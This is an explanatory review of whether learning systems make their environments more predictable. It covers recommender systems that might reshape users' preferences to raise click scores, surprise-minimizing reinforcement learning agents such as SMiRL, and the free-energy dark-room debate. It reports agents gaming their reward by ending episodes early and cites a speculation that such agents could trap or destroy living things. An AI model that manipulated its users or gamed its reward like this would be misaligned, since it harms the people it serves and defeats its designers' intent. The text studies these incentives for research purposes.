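# Do learning systems drift toward making their environments more predictable?

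## What it means for a learner to make its environment more predictable

A recommender system is software that picks which articles, videos or products each user of a platform sees. Suppose its operators score it on how accurately it predicts what users will click. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) pointed out in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* that such a system can raise its score by getting better at predicting clicks, which is presumably what the operators wanted, or by changing its users so that they are easier to predict.

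The same possibility exists for any learning system whose outputs affect its environment. The environment is everything the system observes or acts on, including the people who use it. A system steers when it lowers its error, or raises its score, by changing the environment instead of learning it better. If steering, or anything else the system does, makes the environment less uncertain in a lasting way, the environment has drifted toward predictability.

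Drift is one kind of auto-induced distributional shift, Krueger and colleagues' term for a change in a system's input data caused by the system's own outputs. A crash predictor trained on summer driving will meet unfamiliar data when snow falls, but this is an ordinary shift because the predictor's outputs did not cause it. An auto-induced shift can be welcome, and it need not make the system's forecasts come true. For example, a working collision alarm changes its own data because drivers who hear it brake, which prevents the crash it forecast.

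The best-known claim that drift is already under way comes from Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley. His book *Human Compatible* (2019) discusses the algorithms that select content on social media. These typically maximize click-through, the probability that a user clicks on an item the platform presents. Russell argued that the way to do this is to "change the user's preferences so that they become more predictable", rather than just to present what the user already likes, because the platform can then supply items the user is likely to click. He added that people with more extreme political views tend to click more predictably, and he listed the resurgence of fascism among the consequences.

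Elsewhere Russell has been more guarded. In an interview published as the World Economic Forum's *What is AI?* (2022), he based the claim on "mathematical models that we've built" and said of the effect on society that "we actually don't know the answer", because the platforms keep their records of user behavior closed. The podcast version adds that analysis of the available data sets is suggestive but not conclusive. In *If We Succeed*, Russell (2022) raised only the possibility that a machine could gradually mold a person's preferences so that they are easier to satisfy.

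The claim is best treated as a hypothesis with four parts, each of which could fail separately. Predictable users would have to click more, recommendations would have to be able to make users predictable, and training would have to find the recommendations that do so. The effect on real platforms would also have to be large enough to matter compared with showing people what they already like, which is a much simpler way to get clicks. Only studies of real users can settle that last part.

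### Surprise, entropy and variance

Testing any of this requires a measure of predictability. Surprise is the negative logarithm of the probability that a model assigned to what then happened. With base-2 logarithms, it is measured in bits. An event with a predicted probability of one half has 1 bit of surprise, an event at one quarter has 2 bits, and an event at 1 has none. Entropy is the average surprise of a model whose predicted probabilities match the true ones. For outcomes with true probabilities *p*, it is the sum of −*p* log₂ *p*.

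Suppose a reader opens a news app and picks politics 60% of the time and sport 40% of the time. A politics pick carries 0.74 bits of surprise and a sport pick 1.32 bits, for a weighted average of 0.97 bits. Someone who knows only these frequencies does best by guessing politics every time, which is right 60% of the time. A year later, the same reader picks politics 95% of the time. A sport pick now carries 4.32 bits, but it is so rare that the average falls to 0.29 bits, and guessing politics is right 95% of the time. A model that started out treating the two topics as equally likely would have an average surprise of 1 bit with the original reader. Learning the reader's frequencies could reduce that to 0.97 bits, but it could reach 0.29 bits only if the reader's choices changed.

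Xu, Bi and colleagues (2025), in *Predictability of Complex Systems*, define predictability as the highest accuracy that any forecasting method could reach, given the history so far. They relate it to entropy through a formula that goes back to Fano's inequality, a result in information theory. If *S* is the entropy in bits, *C* the number of possible outcomes and Π the accuracy, then

*S* = −Π log₂ Π − (1 − Π) log₂ (1 − Π) + (1 − Π) log₂ (*C* − 1)

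Solving for Π gives an upper limit on accuracy. With two topics, the last term is zero and the formula gives the 60% and 95% from the example. The same fall in entropy can raise this limit by a lot or a little, depending on where the limit starts. Raising it from 50% to 60% takes a fall of only 0.03 bits, while raising it from 95% to 100% takes 0.29 bits.

Entropy also has to be measured given the history, because a tally of choices can miss patterns in their order. A reader who strictly alternates between politics and sport has a 50/50 tally, which gives one bit of entropy, but anyone who knows the last pick can predict the next. People have a lot of this kind of regularity. Xu and colleagues report that Song and colleagues used records of which cell towers people's phones connected to and estimated that the predictability of human movement can reach 93%. High predictability alone is therefore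 not evidence of drift, which requires the learning system to cause a fall in entropy.

Variance, the average squared distance from the mean, is a related measure for numerical outcomes. It can change while entropy stays the same. If a coin toss sets the temperature to either 10 or 30 degrees, the temperature has one bit of entropy and a variance of 100. If the two possible temperatures are 19 and 21 degrees, the entropy is still one bit, but the variance is 1. A forecaster scored on squared error does much better when the spread narrows, even if the entropy hasn't changed.

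Whether a user has become more predictable also depends on which outcome is being predicted. If the app can show only one topic, and the reader clicks only when it matches the topic they would have picked, then the move from 60/40 to 95/5 raises the click rate from 60% to 95%. Predictability and clicks rise together, as Russell's argument requires. But a user who never clicks on anything is perfectly predictable and earns the platform nothing. And a recommender that raises a user's click rate from 10% to 50% makes clicks harder to predict, since the entropy of click-or-no-click rises from 0.47 bits to 1 bit. That change would raise the score of a system judged on clicks but lower the score of one judged on how accurately it predicts them. A click maximizer benefits from being able to tell which items a user will click on, and Russell's claim has to be read in that sense.

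A policy is the rule by which an agent or recommender chooses its next action. In Russell's description of social media, the policy maps a user's last hundred or thousand interactions to what the recommender sends next. In a feedback loop, the system's outputs shape behavior, the behavior becomes data, and the system is retrained on that data. *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2026) describes recommenders as part of such a loop, in which users' choices determine the training data and the recommendations influence later choices.

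### Changes that look like one another

A system's average surprise can fall because its environment has become less variable or because the system now observes less of it. *Information is Power* (Rhinehart, Wang and colleagues, 2021) shows the difference in a small simulated world with an empty "dark" room and a busy room where two particles move about. The agent sees only a limited area around itself and can stop a particle by tagging it. When rewarded for low surprise in its raw observations, the agent frequently settled in the dark room and left the particles moving. When rewarded for information about the hidden state of the world, it found the particles and watched them but did not stop them. When rewarded for keeping its beliefs about the world concentrated on a few states throughout the episode, it sought out the particles and stopped them. The agent in the dark room also had little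 to surprise it, but only the agent given this third reward made the world itself less variable.

A recommender's environment can also become more predictable because the users who are hard to predict leave, which is a version of the dark room problem. Krueger and colleagues give the example of a media outlet whose inflammatory content attracts people with extreme views and alienates moderates, which can register as an improvement in the recommender's performance. If half of a platform's readers split their choices 60/40 between two options and the other half split theirs 95/5, the best achievable accuracy averages 77.5%. If all the 60/40 readers quit, it rises to 95%, although nobody's habits have changed. This counts as drift if the environment is the platform's user base, but not if it is the public, which is no more predictable than before.

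Users can also become more alike, which is called homogenization. This is different from becoming more predictable, though people often confuse the two. Suppose half the readers in one population always pick topic A and the other half always pick topic B. Anyone who knows a reader's history can predict that reader perfectly, yet the population is as diverse as two topics allow. In a second population, every reader flips a coin between A and B. These readers all have the same habits, but nobody can predict any of them better than half the time. Both populations produce the same overall totals, half A and half B, so pooled figures can't be used to distinguish them.

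The confusion is understandable, though, because many recommenders suggest items that people with overlapping histories have chosen. For a newcomer with no history, the best guess is right half the time in both populations above. If everyone always picked A, the newcomer would be predictable too. Homogenization therefore helps a predictor most when the predictor has little data on the individual.

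Barlacchi and colleagues measure individual diversity, collective diversity and similarity between users separately. For individual diversity, the variety in one user's choices, they use the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when a user's consumption is spread evenly over items and approaches 1 as it concentrates on a few. For collective diversity, the variety in all users' choices combined, they apply the same coefficient to the total consumption of each item. They measure similarity between two users by dividing the number of items both have consumed by the number that at least one has consumed. In simulations built on Amazon purchases and on listening records from the music service Last.fm, individual diversity fell over 24 simulated months in both cases. Similarity between users rose markedly in the Amazon case but fell slightly in the Last.fm case, so each listener's choices became less varied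 without becoming more like other listeners' choices. None of these measures is entropy. The individual Gini coefficient covers only items that the user has consumed at least once, so a reader who reads only topic A scores 0, the same as a reader who divides their time evenly between A and B.

### Three routes to drift

Designers can make low surprise the stated objective. *SMiRL* (Berseth, Geng and colleagues, 2019) does this with agents that learn by trial and error. A model is fitted to the states the agent has already visited in an episode, and the reward for each new state is the logarithm of the probability the model gives it. This is surprise with the sign reversed, so the agent gets the most reward in familiar states and also benefits from actions that make later states familiar. The paper gives the example of a robot in changeable weather, for which building a shelter brings some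 unfamiliar states at first but steady conditions for a long time afterwards. Because the reward is explicit, nobody has to infer what training rewards, but experiments have to show whether the agent made its environment less variable or only moved to a less variable part of it.

Low surprise can also be a means to some other objective. In Russell's claim, the objective is clicks, and predictable users are the means of getting them. Asked by the podcast's host whether polarization was built in or a by-product, Russell said it was a by-product. In his account, extreme views accompany the predictability that brings in clicks. For a case to fit this description, training must have favored making users more predictable because it increased clicks, so a rise in predictability is not enough by itself.

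Krueger and colleagues provide terms for that condition. An incentive is present if a behavior would raise the score; it is hidden if the training method would not find that behavior, and revealed if it would. When a learner is myopic, meaning that it is trained only on the immediate result of each output, an incentive to change its users may be present but hidden. Testing for the condition therefore requires comparing training methods, or comparing what one method finds with and without the payoff. In an online discussion of *Is The YouTube Algorithm Radicalizing You?*, a commenter proposed a test of the second kind, asking whether training would select a model that served less extreme political content if such content did not make people's views more predictable. The commenter guessed that it would not, because such content gets clicks in the short term anyway. If that guess is right, Russell's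 explanation would be wrong even if users did become more extreme and more predictable.

Finally, drift can be a by-product that nothing in training rewards. Many recommenders assume that tastes do not change. *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (2024) gives two examples: matrix factorization, which treats a table of users' ratings as constant, and the contextual bandit, which treats each rating as a noisy function of a fixed set of preferences. Any effect such algorithms have on tastes is a side effect, but the feedback loop still operates. A reader who picks politics 60% of the time gets more politics after the next retraining, clicks on more of it partly because more is shown, and so produces data that seem to confirm the model.

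*What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) notes that repeated selection may reflect an existing preference, earlier exposure, or both, and extends this point to AI assistants, whose replies may shape what a user asks next. It adds that the process does not always escalate. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (Ashton and Franklin, 2022) observes that when a system keeps learning from its users, it becomes difficult to know whether the system has learned about them, whether they have changed, or whether the system has taught them to behave in ways that raise its score. Examining the system's objective will not reveal an effect that is a by-product, because the effect is not part of the objective. Identifying it requires a counterfactual baseline, an estimate of how the same users would have changed without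 the system.

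## Reinforcement learning agents rewarded for low surprise

SMiRL is a reinforcement learning method that rewards agents for being in familiar states. The agent acts, receives a numerical reward, and gradually shifts toward actions that earn more reward. Experiments with SMiRL and its successors show when such agents make their surroundings more predictable and when they just move somewhere more predictable.

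### How SMiRL works

SMiRL is short for surprise minimizing reinforcement learning. Berseth and colleagues took the idea from the free-energy principle, a neuroscience theory about how living things maintain their own order.

The agent trains in episodes, each of which is one game or one attempt at a task. After each action, its reward is the log probability of the new state under a density model fitted to the episode's earlier states. The program then adds the new state to its record and refits the model before the next action. Each episode starts with an empty record, but the policy carries over and keeps improving.

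In Tetris, the model treats each cell of the board separately and tracks how often a block has filled it. Suppose a cell was empty in 9 of the first 10 frames. If it is empty in the next frame, it contributes ln 0.9 = −0.11 to the reward. If a block fills it, it contributes ln 0.1 = −2.30. The reward for the whole board is the sum over its cells.

Updating the record matters as much as the reward. Once a block has filled the cell, the record contains 2 filled frames out of 11, so the penalty for a second filled frame is only log(2/11) = −1.70. After seven more filled frames, the record contains equal numbers of filled and empty frames, so both states receive the same reward. SMiRL therefore favors whatever arrangement the agent can maintain, with no built-in preference for an empty board.

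The same board can earn different rewards at different times, because the reward depends on what the agent has seen before. A policy that saw only the board could not tell these situations apart, so Berseth and colleagues also give it the model's current parameters and the number of frames so far. This makes the problem Markovian, meaning that the next reward and situation depend only on the present situation and the chosen action, as standard training algorithms assume. The added information also lets the policy account for how its actions will change the model.

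The justification for the reward is a bound on entropy. Write *d*ₜ for the true distribution of states that the policy produces at time *t*, and *p*ₜ₋₁ for the density model just before that state arrives. Then

Σ *H*(*d*ₜ) = −Σ E[log *d*ₜ(*s*ₜ)] ≤ −Σ E[log *p*ₜ₋₁(*s*ₜ)]

The right-hand side is the agent's expected total surprise, which is the negative of its expected total reward. Predicting with the wrong probabilities can only increase average surprise, so this total can't be less than the entropy on the left, and the two are equal when the model is accurate. Raising the reward therefore lowers an upper bound on the entropy of the states the agent visits.

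SMiRL rewards familiarity, which isn't quite the same as predictability, so it can penalize a regular pattern of change. Jarne Ornia, Delimpaltadakis and colleagues (2023), in *Predictable Reinforcement Learning Dynamics through Entropy Rate Minimization*, point out that an agent can alternate between two states with almost perfect regularity, like the reader who switches between politics and sport. If the SMiRL model only counts visits, this agent's reward would settle at about log 0.5 = −0.69 per step, while an agent that stayed in one state would get close to zero.

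### What the agents learned to do

Berseth and colleagues tested SMiRL on a small version of Tetris, with a board 4 cells wide and 10 high and pieces made of three squares. After 3,000 rounds of training, the agent played without dying, matching an agent trained directly on a penalty for dying. The results are averages over six training runs with different random seeds. Agents trained with two novelty-seeking methods, ICM and RND, built increasingly varied patterns of blocks instead of clearing rows, and their game scores got worse over time.

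In two scenarios from the video game Doom, enemies throw fireballs at the agent. The SMiRL agents learned to dodge them, again over six runs, while the novelty seekers got worse with training. A simulated humanoid, trained in 12 runs per task, learned to brace itself against the ground when it started out sliding toward a cliff. It also learned to stay on a narrow pedestal while random forces pushed it and boxes flew at it. The novelty seekers jumped off both the cliff and the pedestal.

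The haunted house tests whether an agent will accept surprise now to avoid it later. Enemies chase the agent through hallways but cannot enter a safe room. The doors on the way to this room change position between episodes, so the agent must pass through unfamiliar states to find them. The trained agent searched for the doors and had more surprise early in the episode but much less later. SMiRL alone explored too little to discover the safe room, so Berseth and colleagues had to add a bonus for visiting new locations.

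These agents succeed in different ways, which SMiRL's reward does not distinguish. In Tetris, the pieces still arrive at random, but the agent keeps the board within a narrow range of arrangements, so it has changed its environment, at least while it keeps playing. In the haunted house, the agent gets away from the enemies, which remain as active as before. On the cliff, the agent steadies mostly its own body.

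The agents also found a less useful way to reach familiar states. In Doom, they learned to end the episode as fast as possible because restarting returned them to a similar starting point, so Berseth and colleagues had to make them invulnerable during training. In Tetris, an agent could lose quickly by stacking its pieces in one tower, so the researchers let the episode continue after a loss, with a cleared board but the same record of past states. The agents' success at playing Tetris without losing therefore depended partly on rules that kept them from lowering surprise more easily by losing.

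In another experiment, the experimenters started the density model with boards they had chosen, which showed a box or a checkerboard pattern. The agent then arranged its pieces to resemble the pattern. This is a clear case of steering, because the agent moved its environment toward what its model already treated as likely, even though the model had not learned the pattern from that environment.

### Unstable worlds, static worlds and the search for novelty

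Berseth and colleagues call environments like Tetris and Doom unstable because they become more disorderly if the agent does nothing useful. In a static maze, an agent can get very low surprise by standing still, so it may learn nothing else from the reward.

They measure this difference with the relative entropy gap. For each game, they estimate the entropy of the states visited by a random policy, by SMiRL and by RND, which rewards an agent for observations on which a predictor network still makes large errors. They subtract the random policy's entropy from each of the other two and add the differences. A negative total means that SMiRL could remove more disorder than RND could add. The table gives some of their results, averaged over three runs.

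| Game | RND minus random | SMiRL minus random | Relative entropy gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tetris | 1.5 | −11.9 | −10.4 |
| TakeCover (Doom) | −1.2 | −7.3 | −8.5 |
| DefendTheLine (Doom) | −0.3 | −43.1 | −43.4 |
| Carnival (Atari) | 20.4 | −23.1 | −2.7 |
| RiverRaid (Atari) | −5.5 | 5.8 | 0.3 |
| Gravitar (Atari) | 30.8 | −26.5 | 4.3 |
| Berzerk (Atari) | 17.2 | −2.9 | 14.3 |

In Tetris, entropy was 17.1 with random play and 5.2 with SMiRL. RND raised it only to 18.6, since random play already produces about as much disorder as the game allows. The size of these differences depends on how the program represents each game's state, so DefendTheLine's figure of −43.1 does not mean that it became calmer than Tetris. The relative gap can also hide a large effect, as in Gravitar, where SMiRL lowered entropy by 26.5 but the gap is positive because RND raised it by even more. Rewarding low surprise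 also doesn't guarantee that training will achieve it, since the agent rewarded for it in RiverRaid ended up with higher entropy than the random policy.

Rewarding novelty is the older and more common approach. *Surprise-Based Intrinsic Motivation for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017) describes agents rewarded for events that their learned model of the world did not predict. These agents explored efficiently on several hard benchmarks. Such a reward helps where little happens until the agent does something new. It can also be combined with SMiRL, as in the haunted house, because novelty seekers usually measure surprise against all their training experience, while SMiRL measures it only within an episode.

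Novelty-seeking agents can be distracted by noise. Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026) prove this in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* for a simple machine with an alarm that may or may not ring one day. At the start, the agent can either make an inspection that reveals whether the alarm will ever ring but leaves a display switched off afterward, or keep the display on and watch random digits and colors whose probabilities it already knows. An agent that maximizes the surprise of its observations always skips the inspection, however much it discounts the future. An agent that minimizes surprise would choose to inspect, but largely because this switches off the display. Neither reward tracks what the agent has learned about the world.

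### Agents that choose between more and less surprise

Since the better choice depends on the environment, Hugessen, Creus Castanyer and colleagues (2024), in *Surprise-Adaptive Intrinsic Motivation for Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, built an agent that can switch. At the start of each episode, a simple selection algorithm decides whether to reward the agent for low or high surprise. It favors whichever option has produced the larger difference from a random agent, measured as

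|*H*(agent) − *H*(random)| / *H*(random)

where *H* is the entropy of the states visited in an episode. The reasoning is that an agent whose entropy differs a lot from that of random behavior must have some control over its environment.

They compared this adaptive agent with agents that only minimized or only maximized surprise, using five runs each. In a static maze, the minimizer stood still and the maximizer found the exit. In a field of randomly moving butterflies, the minimizer caught them, which removed a source of disorder, while the maximizer left them flying. The adaptive agent learned to find the exit in the maze, and on a large field it caught more than half of the butterflies. On a small field, where even a random agent catches most of them, it learned to avoid them. An agent that learns to control entropy may therefore increase or reduce disorder, and the direction can change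 with the size of the field.

SMiRL did less well in a later test. In *Principled Direction-Free Intrinsic Motivation through Model-Free Epistemic Free-Energy Estimators*, Furutanpey and Dustdar (2026) ran it 15 times on small versions of the same two worlds. In the maze, its best success rate averaged 0.01. In the butterfly world, it caught 2.71 butterflies per episode, compared with 2.29 for a random walker and 3.26 for the novelty-seeking RND, which also solved the maze. The runs were much shorter than Hugessen and colleagues' (250,000 steps in the butterfly world, against 10 million), so SMiRL might have improved with more training. Still, the result weakens the generalization that surprise minimizers suit noisy worlds and novelty seekers suit quiet ones. Furutanpey and Dustdar say they would expect RND to succeed when noise is spread fairly evenly, as it is in these worlds.

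Their own agent, PRIME, uses one reward in both phases, which is the information the next state gives about how the world works minus a penalty for randomness that learning cannot remove. At first the information term dominates and the agent explores. Once it has little left to learn, the penalty steers it toward less random outcomes. It caught 3.47 butterflies per episode, and its success rate in the maze peaked at 0.79 before falling to 0.04 late in training, when the exit no longer offered any information. The late preference for less random outcomes comes from the penalty the designers added, not from learning about the world.

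### Gaining control by gathering information

SMiRL assumes that the agent can see the whole state of the world. When the agent can see only part of it, looking away is often the easiest way to avoid surprise, as in the experiment with the dark and busy rooms. Rhinehart and colleagues dealt with this by giving the agent a learned model that keeps track of things out of view. Their main reward, IC2, is high when the agent's current belief about the world is close to the average of its beliefs earlier in the episode. An unseen moving object makes those beliefs uncertain, which is why the agent in that experiment went looking for the particles.

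This works only if the model represents the hidden object, so here too the agent that reduces surprise relied on another that seeks it. Rhinehart and colleagues trained a separate exploration policy to find whatever the model predicted badly, and used the data it collected to improve the model.

Each method had 150 test trials, 50 from each of three training runs. In a room with a bouncing box, the IC2 agent tended to walk up to the box and freeze it. A variant with an added reward for gaining information tended to pin the box against a wall, where it bounced between the wall and the agent. In a Doom arena, the IC2 agent turned steadily and shot the approaching monsters. Another variant shot the monsters it could see and then swung its view back and forth across the area it had just cleared, so it changed part of its environment and avoided looking at the rest.

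In the room experiments, Rhinehart and colleagues also measured the entropy of the objects' actual positions, which the agents could not observe directly. This entropy is better evidence that the environment changed than any measure of the agent's own surprise. They conclude from the results that several robots with such rewards would probably learn to trap or disable one another, and that a robot deployed without safeguards among living things might learn to trap or destroy them, unless cooperating with them reduced its uncertainty more.

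### A test with simulated office workers

*Adapting Surprise Minimizing Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Transactive Control* (Arnold, Srivastava and colleagues, 2021) applied SMiRL to a controller whose environment is a group of simulated office workers. The controller sets electricity prices each day, and the workers shift their use away from expensive hours. Its main reward is for reducing the cost of energy. Arnold and colleagues added a SMiRL reward for consumption that resembled earlier days, which they describe as equivalent to rewarding the controller for keeping people's habits steady.

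With a weight of 0.12 on the SMiRL reward, the controller reached its best energy reward after about 50,000 steps, compared with 110,000 without it, and the workers' consumption varied less throughout. A weight of 0.01 made no real difference, and weights of 0.25 or more gave worse results than no SMiRL reward. Consumption also peaked just outside the expensive hours, which would be bad for the grid if many buildings did the same. Arnold and colleagues attribute these peaks to a cost that the reward left out, not to SMiRL.

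Consumption also became steadier under the ordinary controller, but later. That controller's reward did not depend on steadiness, so this looks like a by-product, perhaps of prices settling as training converged. The simulated workers respond to prices in a fixed way, so the results can't show whether real people would become more predictable.

### Rewarding predictable behavior on top of a task

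Other methods keep an ordinary task as the main objective and add a bonus for predictability. Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine (2021), in *Robust Predictable Control*, charge the agent for the information it uses. The agent compresses each observation into a code *z* and chooses its action from that code. Its reward becomes

*r* + λ [log *m*(*z*ₜ₊₁ | *z*ₜ, *a*ₜ) − log φ(*z*ₜ₊₁ | *s*ₜ₊₁)]

Here *r* is the task reward, λ is the penalty per unit of information, φ is the encoder that turns state *s* into a code, and *m* is a model that predicts the next code from the current code and action *a*. The objective penalizes the agent only for information in each new code that its model had not already predicted. The agent can therefore reduce the penalty by predicting better or by going where prediction is easier.

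In a driving simulation, agents with a tight limit on the information they could use overtook fewer cars. In a version without overtaking, they left a larger gap to the car in front. They used more information when another car was within 15 meters, which they could avoid by staying more than 30 meters back. The agents kept away from situations where other drivers' actions mattered, but did not make those drivers more predictable. Eysenbach and colleagues found that such agents cope better with missing observations and altered physics, but often earn less task reward in training.

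Jarne Ornia and colleagues subtract a multiple of the entropy rate from the task reward. This rate is the average uncertainty about the next state given the states before it, so unlike SMiRL's tally, it does not penalize regular alternation. On a simulated highway, their agents slowed down and stopped overtaking. With the strongest penalty, average speed was 5.05, compared with 5.62 for PPO, a standard training method. The entropy rate fell from −0.88 to −1.51 (entropy can be negative for continuous quantities). At a roundabout, they kept up a high speed instead, to get through the main source of complexity as fast as possible. *Trajectory Entropy Reinforcement Learning for Predictable and Robust Control* (2025) penalizes the entropy of the agent's sequence of actions, given its representation of the states. That makes the agent easier to predict, but it doesn't directly reward a more predictable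 environment.

Jarne Ornia and colleagues motivate their method by saying that ordinary reinforcement learning agents have no incentive to be predictable, and that training often pushes them to act more randomly so that they explore. An ordinary reward has no explicit term for predictability, but predictable behavior can still help an agent earn it. On the highway task, the agents with the strongest penalty earned more task reward per episode than PPO, 20.89 against 18.88, because their episodes lasted longer. The results vary widely, but they suggest that the task reward already favored calmer driving and that the PPO agent had not fully learned it.

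Hugessen and colleagues also trained agents on the games' own scores, which gives a more direct look at ordinary learners. In simplified versions of the Atari games Seaquest, Space Invaders and Asterix, these agents ended up with about the same entropy as random agents. In Tetris, where survival depends on keeping the board in order, agents trained on the game's reward and agents trained for low surprise both consistently survived for the full 200 steps.

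## The free-energy principle and the dark-room objection

Karl Friston, a neuroscientist at University College London, developed the free-energy principle, from which Berseth and colleagues took the idea for SMiRL. Friston claims that organisms act to keep their surprise low. If they do, and if they do it partly by changing their surroundings, then every organism might tend to make its environment more predictable. The standard objection is that such an organism would do better to find a dark, silent room and stay there.

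### Free energy as a bound on surprise

*Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* (Bruineberg, Rietveld and colleagues, 2018) starts from the fact that an organism can survive in only some of the states it could occupy. A rabbit, for example, is usually eating, sheltering, sleeping or mating, and is rarely in a lethal situation. These frequencies define a probability for everything the animal might sense. In humans, a body temperature near 37 °C is probable and so has low surprise, while 29 °C or 41 °C has high surprise and threatens life. An organism that stays alive therefore keeps the entropy of its sensations low. As *Reinforcement Learning or Active Inference?* (2009) puts it, "if you search out things you expect, you will avoid surprises."

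An organism usually can't calculate its surprise, because it would have to add up the probabilities of everything that could have caused what it senses. In Friston's theory it lowers a substitute that it can calculate, the variational free energy. Write *o* for the observation, *x* for the hidden state of the world that caused it, *p* for the organism's model and *Q* for its current belief about *x*. Then, averaging over *Q*,

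*F* = E[log *Q*(*x*) − log *p*(*o*, *x*)] = −log *p*(*o*) + KL[*Q*(*x*) ‖ *p*(*x* | *o*)]

The first term on the right is the surprise. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the belief is from the one that Bayes' rule would give. A divergence is never negative, so free energy is never lower than surprise.

Suppose a mouse's model gives a 10% chance that a hawk is overhead, an 80% chance of seeing a shadow if there is a hawk, and a 20% chance if there isn't. A shadow then has a probability of 26% and a surprise of 1.94 bits. If a shadow passes and the mouse keeps its belief at 10%, its free energy is 2.12 bits. If it instead uses Bayes' rule to raise its belief to 31%, its free energy falls to 1.94 bits. Perception can't lower it further, so the mouse would have to change what it senses, for example by running under a bush. Seeing no shadow has a surprise of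 only 0.43 bits.

Like the agent in the haunted house, the mouse has only moved somewhere safer, and the hawk is still in the sky. The mouse could also have changed its environment by digging a burrow. Free energy doesn't distinguish between these two kinds of action, so we can't use the principle alone to determine how often organisms change their environments.

### Why not stay in the dark?

Sun and Firestone (2020), in *The Dark Room Problem*, direct the objection at predictive processing, a closely related family of theories in which the mind's core aim is to minimize its prediction errors. Almost nothing in a dark, soundproof room is hard to predict, yet people find long stays in one unbearable. Hunger doesn't explain why they leave because, as the philosopher Colin Klein pointed out, someone lying in the dark can predict that they will get hungrier and then die. These theories have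 to explain why minimizing prediction error would make that person get up.

*The Problems with Prediction* describes the dark-room problem as several related concerns. *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* (2013) separates the question of why a surprise minimizer doesn't seek out an empty environment from the question of why it would actively explore new ones.

Friston, Thornton and Clark answered the first question in 2012 by arguing that surprise is always relative to a model, and that an animal's model includes expectations that come from its body and its evolution. *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* expresses this by distinguishing *H*[*S*], the entropy of the states an agent visits, from *H*[*S* | *m*], their long-term surprise given the agent's model *m*. An animal that expects to be fed and hydrated will find starving in a dark room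 very surprising, however steady the darkness is. *Active Inference. The Free Energy Principle in Mind, Brain, and Behavior* gives the same answer to the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith's recent version of the objection.

This reply works only if the animal has some expectations that experience, including time in the dark room, doesn't overwrite. SMiRL's model would not meet that condition, since an agent that stayed in the dark would soon expect darkness.

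Sun and Firestone doubt that people have the right kind of expectations. A thirsty person who predicts that they will drink can remove the error by drinking or by giving up the prediction, and the second is often easier. If they could not revise the prediction, only drinking would work. But people go without water when it is unsafe, or when they are fasting or on hunger strike. A prediction that includes all these exceptions starts to look like a description of what people do rather than the mechanism that makes them do it.

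Sun and Firestone compare the claim that "people leave dark rooms because they predict that they will" with B. F. Skinner's attempt to explain all behavior by reinforcement. When Noam Chomsky pointed to unrewarded activities such as talking to oneself, Skinner answered that people find them self-reinforcing. Chomsky objected that this answer either is false or applies to every behavior. Sun and Firestone think the dark-room claim has the same weakness.

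Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark, in *Controlled Optimism* (2020), reply that the expectations have to be optimistic. A starving animal keeps predicting adequate blood sugar, and the resulting error drives it to look for food. Whether a prediction gives way depends on its precision, meaning the confidence the brain places in it. A hunger striker's social or ideological expectations temporarily have more precision than those from the body. Van de Cruys and colleagues also call the theory highly testable because, once someone specifies an organism, its niche and its initial expectations, all of the organism's later behavior must follow from minimizing long-term prediction error.

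In their answer, *Optimism and Pessimism in the Predictive Brain* (2020), Sun and Firestone add an intravenous drip and a thermostat to the dark room, so that it satisfies every bodily expectation. They doubt that anyone would stay in this "Homeostatic Room" either. The theory could say that people leave because they optimistically expect to see friends and go on hikes, but an expectation is optimistic only if the person wants the outcome, and the theory was supposed to explain behavior without separate desires. Pessimism is also a problem, because someone who predicts that they will drink too much tonight may ask friends to stop them, even though drinking would make the prediction come true.

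Fisher and Hohwy (2024), in *The Universal Optimism of the Self-Evidencing Mind*, accept part of this consequence. They describe the behavior of free-energy agents as a self-fulfilling prophecy, and note that an agent can predict "doom and gloom" and then look for observations that confirm it. In their view, reality limits such predictions, since predicting coffee will not produce a cup if there is no coffee. That explains how false expectations fail, but not why the worried drinker acts against a prediction that would be easy to fulfill.

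The 2012 reply answers the narrow objection, because a creature with fixed expectations about food and company has no reason to stay in a dark room. But under this reply, low surprise no longer implies a simple or steady environment. To predict the creature's behavior, a researcher has to know its expectations in advance, and none of the replies gives a way to measure them before observing that behavior.

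Klein sides with Sun and Firestone for a different reason. In an unpublished letter, *Predictive Processing* (2020), he considers someone who opens the front door and finds an elephant. If the brain passes on only a small error signal, it needs many rounds of guessing to identify the animal, and that delay would be dangerous if the animal were a lion. If the brain passes on a detailed signal, it could have sent a description of the elephant instead. Klein allows that error signals work well for some tasks, including motor control, but he argues that a mathematical description can fit behavior without describing the mechanism that produces it.

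### Expected free energy

The second question was why a surprise minimizer would explore. Seth, Millidge and colleagues, in *Curious Inferences* (2020), argue that leaving the room raises prediction error for a while but lowers it in the long run, because the agent learns how the world works. The formal version replaces free energy with expected free energy, which scores a policy π by its likely results. Write *g*(*o*) for the observations the agent prefers, expressed as a probability distribution. Then

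*G*(π) = −E[log *g*(*o*)] − E[KL(*Q*(*x* | *o*) ‖ *Q*(*x* | π))]

The first term is the average surprise of the predicted observations when *g* supplies the probabilities. The second is the expected information gain, or how much the observations will change the agent's beliefs about hidden states. The agent picks the policy with the lowest *G*, and information gain is subtracted, so other things equal it prefers policies that it expects to be more informative.

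Suppose an agent's preferred distribution gives 40% to darkness, 40% to finding food and 20% to finding nothing. If the agent stays in the dark room, darkness is certain, so *G* is 1.32 bits. Outside is a cupboard with an even chance of containing food. Opening it has an average surprise of 1.82 bits but provides one bit of information, so *G* is 0.82 bits and the agent goes out. Without the information term, it would stay. Once the agent knows what is in the cupboard, looking again provides no information, so it no longer has a reason to explore.

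Sun and Firestone object that Seth and colleagues never specify how long the long run is. The predictions would differ over a day, a lifetime and the history of a species. People also replay favorite songs, though they learn little from them, and a terminally ill patient may finally take an exciting trip with no time left to benefit from what they learn. Seth and colleagues concede that the approach may not explain the details of poetry reading or rollercoaster riding. They regard the free-energy principle as a framework for generating testable hypotheses, not as a hypothesis itself.

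*The Free Energy Principle for Perception and Action* (2022) also writes expected free energy as risk plus ambiguity:

*G*(π) = KL[*Q*(*o* | π) ‖ *g*(*o*)] + E[*H*(*o* | *x*)]

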